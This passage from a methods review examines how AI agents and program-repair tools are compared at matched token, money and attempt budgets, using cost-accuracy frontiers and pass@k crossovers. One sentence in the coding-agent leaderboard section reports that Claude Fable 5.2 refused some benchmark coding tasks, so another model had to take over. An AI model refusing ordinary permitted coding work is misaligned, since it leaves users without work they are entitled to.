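With Gemini and Qwen, the plain agent solved more tasks than every memory agent and used fewer tokens. With GPT-5.4-mini, it also solved the most tasks but used more tokens than AWM and ReasoningBank, so those two comparisons are undecided. Memory agents use extra tokens partly because building and searching the memory takes extra calls, and partly because the scaffold often inserts the retrieved material into the prompt at every step.

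The plain agent had another advantage, a rule that removed duplicate text from the page descriptions. Hajimiri and colleagues ran it with Gemini without this rule, and averaged over all the tasks, it solved about 45% with 83,000 tokens. When it was also limited to ten steps, it solved about 41%, level with the best memory agent, so the extra steps account for its lead.

Hajimiri and colleagues matched the budgets only roughly, through the step limit, because token use varies from task to task and differs among the three memory agents. They also point out that WebArena's tasks are mostly unrelated. A memory might be worth the tokens it uses when later tasks depend on earlier ones, or when the agent builds its library once and uses it for a long time.

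### Several agents or one

Multi-agent systems divide a task among several copies of a model, or among different models, so they make many calls by design. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies of these systems and found 123 comparisons in which the multi-agent system beat a single pass by one model. In 53 of these, the lead disappeared or reversed once the single model could sample several answers. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single run was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A simple vote over the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time.

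That vote used fewer tokens than the debate, and the difference can be larger than the number of calls suggests, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. Suppose that $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and that the answer makes up a share $r$ of the tokens in an ordinary sample, the rest being the prompt. If the agents read only the previous round, a debate costs as many tokens as

$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

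independent samples. Five agents and two rounds make ten calls, but with $r = 0.5$ they cost as much as 20 samples.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect little from the extra agents. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that a single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that agents would pass on after reading $C$. The messages derive from $C$, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality they can't contain more information about the answer:

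$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

An ideal reader of $C$ would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of $M$. But real models are not ideal readers, and Tran and Kiela predicted that several agents would help when the context is hard to use. They tested this by replacing part of the context with random tokens. The single agent did better when they replaced 30%, but a chain of agents did clearly better when they replaced 70%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that the inequality is about information, not computation, so it can't show whether debate or voting is the better use of a given number of tokens.

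Experiments with similar budgets disagree on whether debate beats voting, though the margins are small. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found debate 1.5 points behind voting at equal tokens. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports debate 1.3 points ahead of voting on the same benchmark at comparable compute. It also reports a 2.7-point lead over voting for mixture-of-agents, where models combine the answers of an earlier layer. In that study, debate did better with many agents and few rounds, so the debate's design may explain some of the disagreement.

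Systems that design their own teams of agents have done worse. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them with a vote over five samples, on tasks that included SWE-bench Lite. The vote usually won, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard maths questions, where some of the systems won with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those systems also cost more than the vote, so a vote over more samples might have matched them. A team that the researchers designed by hand beat the vote with most models, on financial problems they had written to suit a division of labour.

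In coding, *EvoMAS* (2026) reports that its multi-agent system kept its lead when the single agent was given a larger budget. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, one run of SWE-agent, an open coding agent, solved 70.4% of the tasks with 2.7 million tokens. Repeating the agent until it had used 31 million tokens raised this only to 71.4%, which was 7.7 points behind the multi-agent system at a matched budget. However, the baseline may have been weak. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the repeated runs scored 33.6%, the same as one run, even though a task counted as solved if any run succeeded. Independent runs nearly always raise the score under that rule, so these runs may have been nearly identical. A baseline of repeated attempts also needs tuning, especially of the temperature, so that the attempts differ.

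*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that coordinating several agents brings diminishing returns once a single agent is already strong, based on 260 configurations with standardised tools, prompts and compute. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that the earlier study matched the average number of reasoning tokens. The 2026 study instead enforces a limit on every task, shared by all the agents. The difference matters because a system that only has to meet an average can save tokens on easy tasks and use them on hard ones, while a system with a fixed limit per task can't.

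### Why one budget is not enough

Somebody has to choose the shared budget, and any choice suits some systems better than others. Tran and Kiela gave each system between 100 and 10,000 thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. On average over four models and two sets of questions, debate led the single agent by 37.0% to 29.0% at 100 tokens. The single agent led by 41.8% to 38.8% at 1,000 tokens, and the two were almost level at 10,000, at 42.6% and 42.0%. A paper that reported only one of these budgets could have concluded that debate was better, that the single agent was better, or that they were about equal.

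The usual solution is to run each system at many budgets and compare the whole curves. Each system should also be free to use a larger budget in the way that suits it. *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of agents that write code along with a proof of its correctness, shows why. For its multi-agent system, one larger run was better than two independent copies up to a budget of about 1,200 calls, but for sequential agents this was true only up to about 22 calls. At 1,000 calls, the multi-agent system should therefore be compared with a sequential agent that restarts many times, since a single sequential run would waste most of its budget.

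Evaluators can reduce the expense of a sweep. They can draw independent attempts from a frozen pool like the one Olausson and colleagues used. With an agent, they can run each task once under a high step limit and note when it finished, provided that the agent doesn't know the limit and plan around it. Picking the baseline's best point after seeing the sweep's results would overstate the baseline, just as selective tuning overstates a method. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends choosing the setting on separate tasks or fitting a curve to all the points.

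### Backbones with different prices or habits

Equal token budgets are also roughly equal money budgets when two systems share a backbone, but not when their backbones differ. At the prices that Wang and colleagues recorded in August 2023, 8,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output cost 2 cents with GPT-3.5 and 36 cents with GPT-4. With equal token budgets, GPT-4 would have cost 18 times as much, while equal money budgets would have allowed 18 attempts with GPT-3.5 for each one with GPT-4. Both comparisons could have been correct even if GPT-4 had won the first and lost the second.

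The same problem arises inside a system that mixes models. Wang and colleagues ran tree-of-thoughts on 100 puzzles with GPT-4 proposing the steps and either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 rating them. Using GPT-3.5 as the rater lowered the cost from $159.87 to $33.53 and accuracy from 76% to 72%. Most of that saving would not show up if the budget were measured in tokens.

Models also differ in how much they write. Under the same limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, Tran and Kiela's single agent used roughly 670 to 790 on average with Qwen3-30B, depending on whether it and the multi-agent system it was compared with answered correctly. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it used only about 220 to 290, although they warn that the Gemini counts are approximate. A limit that one model rarely reaches may cut another off before it answers. A customer who pays by the token may want wordy models to be penalised, but a researcher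 who wants to know which model can solve more problems would have to raise the limit until neither runs out.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that an evaluator might equalise, including tokens, money, time and calls to outside tools, and argues that no comparison can equalise all six. The evaluator should therefore name the ones to match before seeing any results, and should compare money when the models' prices differ. Even then, no single limit gives both systems a reasonable run when one attempt with an expensive model costs more than a cheap system can usefully spend on the whole task.

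## Reporting accuracy together with cost

When no single budget suits every system, an evaluator can run each system with the budget it needs and plot its accuracy against its cost per task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) recommend such plots in *AI Agents That Matter* because anyone can raise accuracy just by calling the model more times.

Readers who want to compare systems at equal budgets can still use a plot of accuracy against cost. A vertical line at a chosen cost shows the accuracy of each system, and a horizontal line at a chosen accuracy shows how much each system costs to reach it. This requires running each system at several budgets, so that it has a curve rather than a single point.

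### How to read a frontier

Suppose that three repair systems have run on the same set of bugs:

| System | Cost per bug | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 40% |
| B | $0.50 | 48% |
| C | $0.90 | 72% |

The cost-accuracy frontier is the set of systems that no other system beats on both cost and accuracy. All three systems are on it, since each one costs more than the one above it but fixes more. If B cost $1.00, C would be cheaper and more accurate, so B would no longer be on the frontier.

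Even at $0.50, B is a poor choice. A user could toss a coin for each bug and send it to A or C. Over many bugs this costs $0.50 per bug on average and fixes 56% of them, 8 points more than B for the same money. In general, a user who picks A with probability $p$ and C otherwise gets

$$\text{cost} = p\,c_A + (1-p)\,c_C, \qquad \text{accuracy} = p\,a_A + (1-p)\,a_C$$

where $c$ and $a$ are each system's cost and accuracy. As $p$ goes from 1 to 0, these values trace the straight line from A to C. Kapoor and colleagues therefore make their frontier convex, which means that they drop any system lying below a line between two others. A and C stay, and B goes.

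The slope of that line gives the marginal cost, the price of each extra bug fixed. Moving from A to C adds $0.80 per bug and fixes 32 more bugs in every hundred, so each extra fix costs $0.80 / 0.32 = $2.50. C's average cost per fix is $1.25, which makes the upgrade look cheaper than it is. C is the best choice for a user who values a fix at more than $2.50, A is the best choice for one who values it at less, and B isn't the best choice at any value.

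Tossing a coin is also a crude way to combine two systems. A team with reliable tests could instead run A on every bug and run C only on those A failed to fix. That would cost $0.10 + 0.6 × $0.90 = $0.64 per bug and fix at least 72%, which beats C on its own. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because the remaining bugs are harder and C may cost more to run on them.

### Three simple baselines on HumanEval

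Kapoor and colleagues tried this in April 2024 on HumanEval, with models that are now long out of date. They tested Reflexion, LDB (which debugs a failed program) and LATS (which searches a tree of alternative programs). All three agents had public code and some of the highest reported scores at the time. Each agent runs its program on the example tests in the problem description and reacts if a test fails. The score comes from a separate set of tests.

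The researchers compared these agents with single calls to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and with three baselines that do no debugging or reflection. The "retry" baseline calls GPT-4 at temperature 0, runs the example tests, and calls it again if one fails, up to five calls in total. This can help because hosted models don't always give the same output, even at temperature 0. "Warming" follows the same procedure but raises the temperature from 0 on the first attempt to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two, so that later attempts differ more from the first. "Escalation" stays at temperature 0 but starts with the small Llama-3 8B and, after each failure, moves on to GPT-3.5, then Llama-3 70B, then GPT-4.

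Kapoor and colleagues ran every agent five times on all 164 problems. The table gives the average accuracy and cost of a full run for the main configurations.

| System | Accuracy | Cost of 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB, GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as debugger | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
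| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 in both roles | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming did not differ significantly in accuracy from the best agent, LDB with GPT-4 in both roles. Kapoor and colleagues report that Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS over 50 times more. The LDB figure does not hold for the version with GPT-3.5 as debugger, which cost slightly less than warming and scored about two points lower. Reflexion and LATS both scored below a single call to GPT-4.

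A single GPT-4 call isn't on the convex frontier, because sending about a quarter of the problems to escalation and the rest to warming would cost the same $1.93 and solve more of them, about 91%. The cost per extra problem solved rises quickly along the frontier: about a cent from GPT-3.5 to escalation, about 16 cents from escalation to warming, and about $24 from warming to the best version of LDB, if LDB's lead of a tenth of a point is real.

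Papers on such agents had attributed their gains to planning, reflection and debugging. On HumanEval, that conclusion was premature, because the baselines used the same example tests without any of these methods and did as well or better. Results with older versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were similar. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether the more elaborate methods help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

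These costs cover running the agents but not tuning them. In a second experiment, on HotPotQA, Kapoor and colleagues used DSPy, a library that optimises prompts automatically, to search for prompts that were both accurate and short. Compared with DSPy's default methods, this cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The search cost a few dollars, which the savings covered after about 1,350 questions. A plot of running costs alone therefore suits a heavily used product better than a tool that is tuned and then used on only a few hundred bugs.

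### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The group later built a leaderboard around such plots. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 agent runs, which cost about $40,000 and covered nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. HAL's software logs every model call and converts the tokens into dollars at current prices. For each benchmark, the leaderboard draws a convex frontier that starts at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a user can always choose not to run an agent.

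Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. The most expensive model was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lowered it. According to Princeton University's *HAL* site, Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40.0% on Online Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, and cost $1,577, while GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold scored 42.3% and cost $171. The site lists a wider relative cost gap on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, where o3 with tools cost $111.11 and o4-mini without tools cost $1.74, though both scored 9.2%.

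Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, in seven of the nine benchmarks, although it was far from the strongest model. It cost $0.10 per million input tokens, while Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15. A very cheap system has few competitors at similar prices, so its place on the frontier is weak evidence of quality.

HAL also compared scaffolds built for a single benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, which a ranking by accuracy alone would not have shown.

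A frontier can also omit systems that were too expensive to test. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected the runs to cost about $20,000. All the models in the paper date from 2025 or earlier, and Princeton has since paused adding new ones while it works on measuring reliability. The individual rankings are therefore out of date, but the paper is still useful evidence that cost and accuracy were only loosely connected.

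### What an extra correct answer costs

In the student workshop paper *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) applied the same approach to five ways of using one backbone, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The baseline is a single run of a plain ReAct loop. One variant adds a call that reviews the finished run and may rewrite the answer. Two variants run the agent three times, then either take a vote or have the model write a final answer from all three runs. The last is a form of Reflexion with up to seven tries.

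The benchmarks were HotPotQA, FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The table gives accuracy and tokens per task, averaged over three runs of the experiment.

| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, once | 38.3% (9.2k) | 62.2% (3.5k) | 75.7% (3.7k) |
| With one revision | 39.2% (12.4k) | 63.7% (6.0k) | 85.9% (4.8k) |
| Vote over three runs | 44.4% (27.8k) | 63.3% (10.8k) | 79.2% (11.4k) |
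| Answer written from three runs | 42.8% (35.4k) | 66.7% (15.0k) | 87.7% (13.9k) |
| Reflexion | 46.0% (46.6k) | 78.4% (18.7k) | 84.7% (5.7k) |

According to Simhadri, the sampling methods usually use three to five times as many tokens as a single run. On HotPotQA and FEVER, where the agent has to search, they gained between 1 and 6 points. Repeated searches often find the same evidence and lead to the same mistake, while separate runs on GSM8K are more likely to reason differently. Writing an answer from three runs gained 12 points on GSM8K, but a single revision gained 10 with a fraction of the tokens.

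On GSM8K, adding the revision takes about 10,000 tokens for each extra correct answer. Moving from there to an answer written from three runs adds the last two percentage points of accuracy, but takes about 510,000 tokens for each further correct answer. The average for the three-run method, about 16,000 tokens per correct answer, does not show this increase.

Simhadri also measures marginal token use within each method by sorting the tasks it solved from fewest tokens to most and plotting the counts. The curves rise sharply at the end, most of all for Reflexion, whose last few correct answers took many times more tokens than its first.

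The FEVER results also show how one method with an unfair advantage can distort a frontier. With Reflexion included, the convex frontier contains only Reflexion and the single ReAct run. But this version of Reflexion stopped as soon as its answer matched the reference answer, which a real user wouldn't have, so its accuracy and cost both look better than they should. Removing Reflexion puts the revision and the answer written from three runs back on the frontier.

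### Leaderboards that show cost

Several of the main public leaderboards now show cost. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which tests systems on abstract puzzles and unfamiliar interactive environments, plots score against cost per task and connects the points for the same model at different reasoning levels. It leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. ARC Prize's competitions publish costs and also set the same spending limit for every entry, at one time $50 for 120 tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that year's top score as 24% at $0.20 per task.

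Artificial Analysis (2026) added cost, time and tokens per task to its main index of models in June 2026. At that point, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 per task and Claude Fable 5 scored 60 at $3.25. Arena instead calculates the price per task from its users' real agent sessions. Its figures are therefore closer to everyday work, although people may give different models different kinds of task.

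Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex* is the most useful example for coding agents, as it lists the same model at several effort levels. The figures below come from the November 2026 version of its index, which covers 322 tasks with three attempts at each. Fable 5.2 ran in Claude Code, where another model took over after some refusals, and the two GPT models ran in Codex.

| Effort | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
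|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 ($2.49) | 36 ($0.70) | 37 ($0.33) |
| Medium | 53 ($2.89) | 49 ($1.20) | 45 ($0.57) |
| High | 58 ($7.51) | 52 ($2.37) | 47 ($0.76) |
| Extra high | 58 ($15.47) | 53 ($3.20) | 50 ($0.90) |
| Maximum | 56 ($44.22) | 53 ($5.12) | 49 ($1.22) |

At medium effort, Fable matches Astra's best score for $2.89, slightly less than the $3.20 Astra needs to reach it. Fable scores highest at high effort, which costs about a sixth as much as maximum effort. A reader who saw only the bottom row would miss both results and see only that Fable beats Astra by three points for more than eight times the money.

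The dollar figures may still differ from what a given user pays. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* calculates them from list prices per token, with a discount for the share of each prompt that is typically cached. Many developers pay a flat subscription instead, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*.

Cost also depends on whether questions are sent together or one at a time. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, sends the model all its questions about a book in one request. Kapoor and colleagues found that in this setup, retrieving the relevant passages costs half as much as giving the model the whole book. If readers ask one question at a time, a model given the whole book has to process it again for each question, and retrieval costs less than a twentieth as much with about the same accuracy.

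### When several systems are on the frontier

An accuracy-cost frontier often has no single winner, which makes it hard to use for researchers who have to say whether their method is better and for buyers who have to choose one product.

A buyer can usually choose between settings by deciding how much a solved task is worth. If we treat the index scores above as success rates, which is roughly right, moving Fable from medium to high effort costs about $90 for each extra task solved. Of the fifteen settings in the table, Fable at high effort is the best for a company that values a solved task at $200, and Sol at extra-high effort is the best for one that values it at $50. This calculation assumes that a failure costs nothing beyond the model's bill. In program repair, someone may also have to read and reject a wrong patch, which is a reason to pay more for accuracy.

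Researchers can't decide for every reader how much accuracy is worth, but they can still check whether a method's accuracy-cost curve lies above that of repeated sampling. If the two curves cross, the paper should report the range of costs over which the method leads. Saying that a method is on the frontier is a much weaker claim, particularly when the frontier isn't convex, because the cheapest system is then always on it, no matter how few bugs it fixes.

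Leaving the choice to the reader is also more accurate than ranking the systems. A single ranking depends on an unstated value for each solved task, and ranking by accuracy in effect treats that value as infinite.

### What an average cost hides

Suppose one system spends $1.00 on each of 100 bugs, while another spends $0.50 on each of 99 bugs and $50.50 on the last. Both average $1.00 per bug, so if they fix the same number, they appear at the same point on the plot. A company with thousands of bugs might not care which system it uses, but a developer with a $5 limit per bug would.

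Real agents behave like the second system. In one of Simhadri's runs on FEVER, Reflexion used an average of 16,656 tokens per question, but the median was only 5,096 and the maximum was 111,470. Reflexion answered nearly every question correctly in the half that used the fewest tokens, but only 24% in the tenth that used the most. On HotPotQA, it failed all ten of the questions that used the most tokens, after seven tries on each.

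Some of those tokens were useful. Reflexion solved 40 FEVER questions that no other method solved, some of them after several tries. The questions on which it used the most tokens were hard, and a single ReAct run solved only 5.6% of the top quarter. A lower limit would therefore have saved tokens but lost some correct answers. Judging whether that tradeoff is worthwhile requires token counts for individual tasks.

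An average cost can also leave out the worst case. When Kapoor and colleagues repeated their HumanEval experiment with older models, LATS with GPT-3.5 was still running on one problem after five hours. They stopped it, counted the problem as a failure and excluded its time and cost, so the published average cost is lower than the average a user would have paid.

Evaluators can fix most of this by reporting the median and 95th percentile cost alongside the mean, and the share of money spent on failed tasks. It would be even better to release the cost and result of every task. Readers could then estimate the results under a lower cost limit per task by counting every task that cost more than the limit as a failure.

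## Whether the number of attempts changes which system wins

The number of attempts can change which system wins. If the same system won at every budget, unequal budgets would distort only the size of its lead, and a table would still rank the systems correctly even if one tool had 5 attempts per bug and another had 200. To see how the order can change, suppose that system A always fixes half the bugs in a benchmark and never fixes the rest, while system B fixes every bug with probability 0.3 on each independent attempt.

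| Attempts per bug | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| System B | 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |

A scores 50% with either one attempt or five, while B scores 30% with one and 83% with five. A paper that gave A five attempts and B only one would report A ahead by 20 points, although B leads by 33 points when both have five.

### When two curves can cross

Extra attempts don't help on bugs that a system always fixes or never fixes. They help on bugs that it fixes sometimes, and B has only bugs of that kind. To see how this affects pass@k in general, let $S(u)$ be the share of tasks that a system solves with a probability above $u$. Then

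$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-u)^{k-1}\,S(u)\,du$$

For $k = 1$, all values of $u$ have the same weight. As $k$ grows, the weight moves towards $u = 0$, so the score depends more and more on how many tasks the system has any chance of solving.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, uses a formula of this kind to show that two pass@k curves can't cross more often than the two systems' $S(u)$ curves do. In the example, B has the larger share for every $u$ below 0.3 (all tasks against half), and A does from there on (half against none). The shares change order once, so the pass@k curves can cross at most once. They don't have to cross at all. If B's success probability were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the shares would still change order, but B would lead from the first attempt.

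### The same model before and after training

The best-known reversals come from comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model practises on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or code with unit tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained this way with the base models they were trained from, on maths, code and visual tasks. The trained models led with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

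With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions that the models solved. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model on 23 of 25, so few of these questions were solved by luck alone.

In other pairs of models, the same one leads however many attempts each gets. On problems from AIME, a maths competition, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that a trained model with 32 billion parameters led its base model at every number of attempts tested, whereas the lead between a trained model with 7 billion parameters and its base model changed as the number of attempts grew.

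Yang also tested whether the visible crossings could be due to chance. Estimates of pass@20 and pass@21 use the same answers, so separate error bars for each $k$ can't establish a crossing. Yang therefore used error bands that hold for the whole curve at once, and required them to show a clear lead at some number of attempts and a clear deficit at a larger one. Of nine public models tested at token limits typical of earlier work, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for testing several models. Four of the nine came from the study by Yue and colleagues, and all four had curves that visibly crossed.

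Yang then ran four models on 1,060 competition problems, chosen to avoid overlap with one model's training set. Each model had 128 attempts per problem and a generous limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer. The table shows each trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Where it first falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
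| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | between 11 and 61 attempts |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | between 12 and 63 attempts |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no crossing |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no clear crossing |

For the two smaller models, the base version does overtake the trained one, but its lead at 128 attempts is much smaller than the trained version's lead at one. These are small maths models, so the exact crossing points don't apply directly to repair tools. However, the crossings occurred between ten and several hundred attempts, which is how many attempts many repair tools make.

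The losses came from a small group of problems. ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The gain on the first problem raises pass@1 but not pass@128, because the base model also solves it at least once. The second problem changes from solved to unsolved at 128 attempts. The trained models also stopped solving about 2% to 3% of the problems that the base models could solve, and usually converged on a single wrong answer to each.

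A limit on the length of each answer can create or hide a crossing. On one set of 1,000 problems, the curves for DeepScaleR and its base model didn't cross with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but without clear statistical support, and at 32,000 they crossed with clear support. The shortest limit cut off 31% of the base model's answers but only 12% of DeepScaleR's, and an answer without a result counts as wrong. On short coding tasks, DeepScaleR and ProRL had higher pass@1 than their base model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but with a limit of 2,000 they trailed it at every number of attempts up to 64.

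Small crossings are also hard to detect, and adding tasks helps more than adding attempts. For one pair of models, Yang calculates that about a million answers would reveal the base model's later lead 88% of the time if spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% of the time if spread over 1,000. SWE-bench Verified and Defects4J each have fewer than 1,000 tasks, so a real crossing of one or two points could easily go unnoticed on them.

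### Rankings inside a repair loop

When a scaffold returns error messages to the model, the models' ranking can change after a single extra attempt. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) ran seven models at temperature 0 on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and 257 problems from MBPP. After a failed test, the scaffold sent the model its last program and the error message and asked for a corrected version, up to four times. The table gives the cumulative share of problems solved.

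| Model | MBPP, first attempt | MBPP, one repair | MBPP, four repairs | HumanEval, first attempt | HumanEval, four repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 85.6% | 92.6% | 87.2% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.8% | 81.7% | 88.3% | 87.8% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7% | 86.4% | 90.7% | 82.9% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5% | 85.2% | 92.2% | 73.2% | 90.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 65.4% | 77.4% | 83.3% | 75.6% | 89.6% |
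| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8% | 86.8% | 93.8% | 86.6% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6% | 66.9% | 71.6% | 67.1% | 76.8% |

On MBPP, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked sixth on the first attempt but first after one repair, and it stayed first. On HumanEval, Qwen3 32B fell from first to fourth.

The MBPP result is more convincing than the HumanEval one. On MBPP, Flash started 21 problems behind Maverick and finished 3 ahead, so it clearly caught up, though the final order of the two may be partly luck. On HumanEval, Qwen3 started one problem ahead of Maverick and finished two behind. Arimbur ran each model only once for this table. In three further runs, Llama 3.3 70B's first-attempt score on HumanEval varied by five problems, even at temperature 0.

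Qwen3's fall also depends on the repair prompt. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning about the error, Qwen3 reached 97.0% after two repairs, higher than Flash's final score with the plain prompt. Arimbur didn't try the longer prompt with Flash. Qwen3 finished just behind Llama 3.3 70B with repairs, but ahead of it with five independent attempts instead.

Some of the improvement comes from fixing the format of a reply rather than debugging the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-attempt score on HumanEval was low partly because its reasoning text sometimes prevented the scaffold from extracting the code. A second call can fix that problem even if the first program was correct.

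Both benchmarks are easy by current standards, as Arimbur acknowledges, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Arimbur also tried four of the models on 50 harder problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition tasks. Llama 3.1 8B led on the first attempt with 5 solved, and Flash solved none, partly because of the required input and output format. After four repairs, Flash led with 8 and Llama had 6. The sample is tiny, but the first attempt again predicted the final ranking poorly.

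### How quickly the gains run out

In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) let repair loops run for up to ten steps after the first attempt. They tested four published tools and a plain chat loop, each on its own dataset, using Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.2. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code into another language. The table gives the average percentage increase in completed tasks over the previous step, so 100% means the number doubled.

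| Tool and task | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat loop, tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| CASCADE, tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR, code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, code | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| The same, without tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
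| LDB, translation | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Most of the gain came within three or four steps, so comparing a loop of five repairs with one of ten is much safer than comparing no repairs with five. But a shared limit of three would still affect some loops more than others. The plain chat loop still improved by 12.7% at the fourth step, while OpenCodeInterpreter gained almost nothing after the first.

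The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter differ mainly in whether the model sees the tests before it writes its first program. Without the tests, most first attempts failed, but after one repair the model had completed nearly ten times as many tasks. In later steps the two versions improved at similar rates. Comparing only first attempts would make the version without tests look far worse than it is in normal use.

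The gaps between backbones also shrank with more iterations. In LDB, Qwen3.5 completed about 30% of the tasks on the first attempt and Gemma-4 about 85%, but their completion rates levelled off at roughly the same point. The order of the backbones mostly stayed the same, with Gemma-4 generally best and GPT-4o-mini generally worst. CASCADE was an exception, possibly because its developers had tuned it to GPT models.

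The ranking is more stable here than in Arimbur's results. Repairs seem to change it mainly when the models start with similar scores, or when a model's first attempts fail for reasons that are easy to correct. If one model is clearly stronger than another, a few more repairs are more likely to shrink its lead than to reverse it. But Kiecker and colleagues mostly ran each configuration once, so small differences in their curves could be due to chance.

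They also had to rewrite parts of the tools to run them on newer models. They updated INTERVENOR's outdated OpenAI interface and gave OpenCodeInterpreter a continuing conversation in place of a prompt rebuilt from scratch at every step. They concede that both changes slightly alter how the tools work. LDB checked its final result only at the end of the loop, so they added a check after every step. Running several published tools on one backbone model can therefore mean comparing modified versions of them, and a paper that does so should list the modifications.

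### How far published limits differ

Before chat models, many learned repair tools produced patches by beam search, in which the model builds several patches in parallel, one token at a time. After each token, it keeps the most probable unfinished patches and drops the rest. The number it keeps is the beam size, so a beam size of 50 typically produces about 50 candidate patches to test.

*A Survey on Automated Program Repair Techniques* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the beam sizes used on Defects4J: 50 for SequenceR, 100 for Recoder, 200 for RewardRepair, 250 for CIRCLE, and 1,000 for CoCoNut and CURE. Apart from one AlphaRepair setting of 40, the number of candidate patches ranged from 100 for Recoder to 20,000 for CoCoNut. Huang and colleagues warn that such differences may make comparisons unfair and recommend uniform settings.

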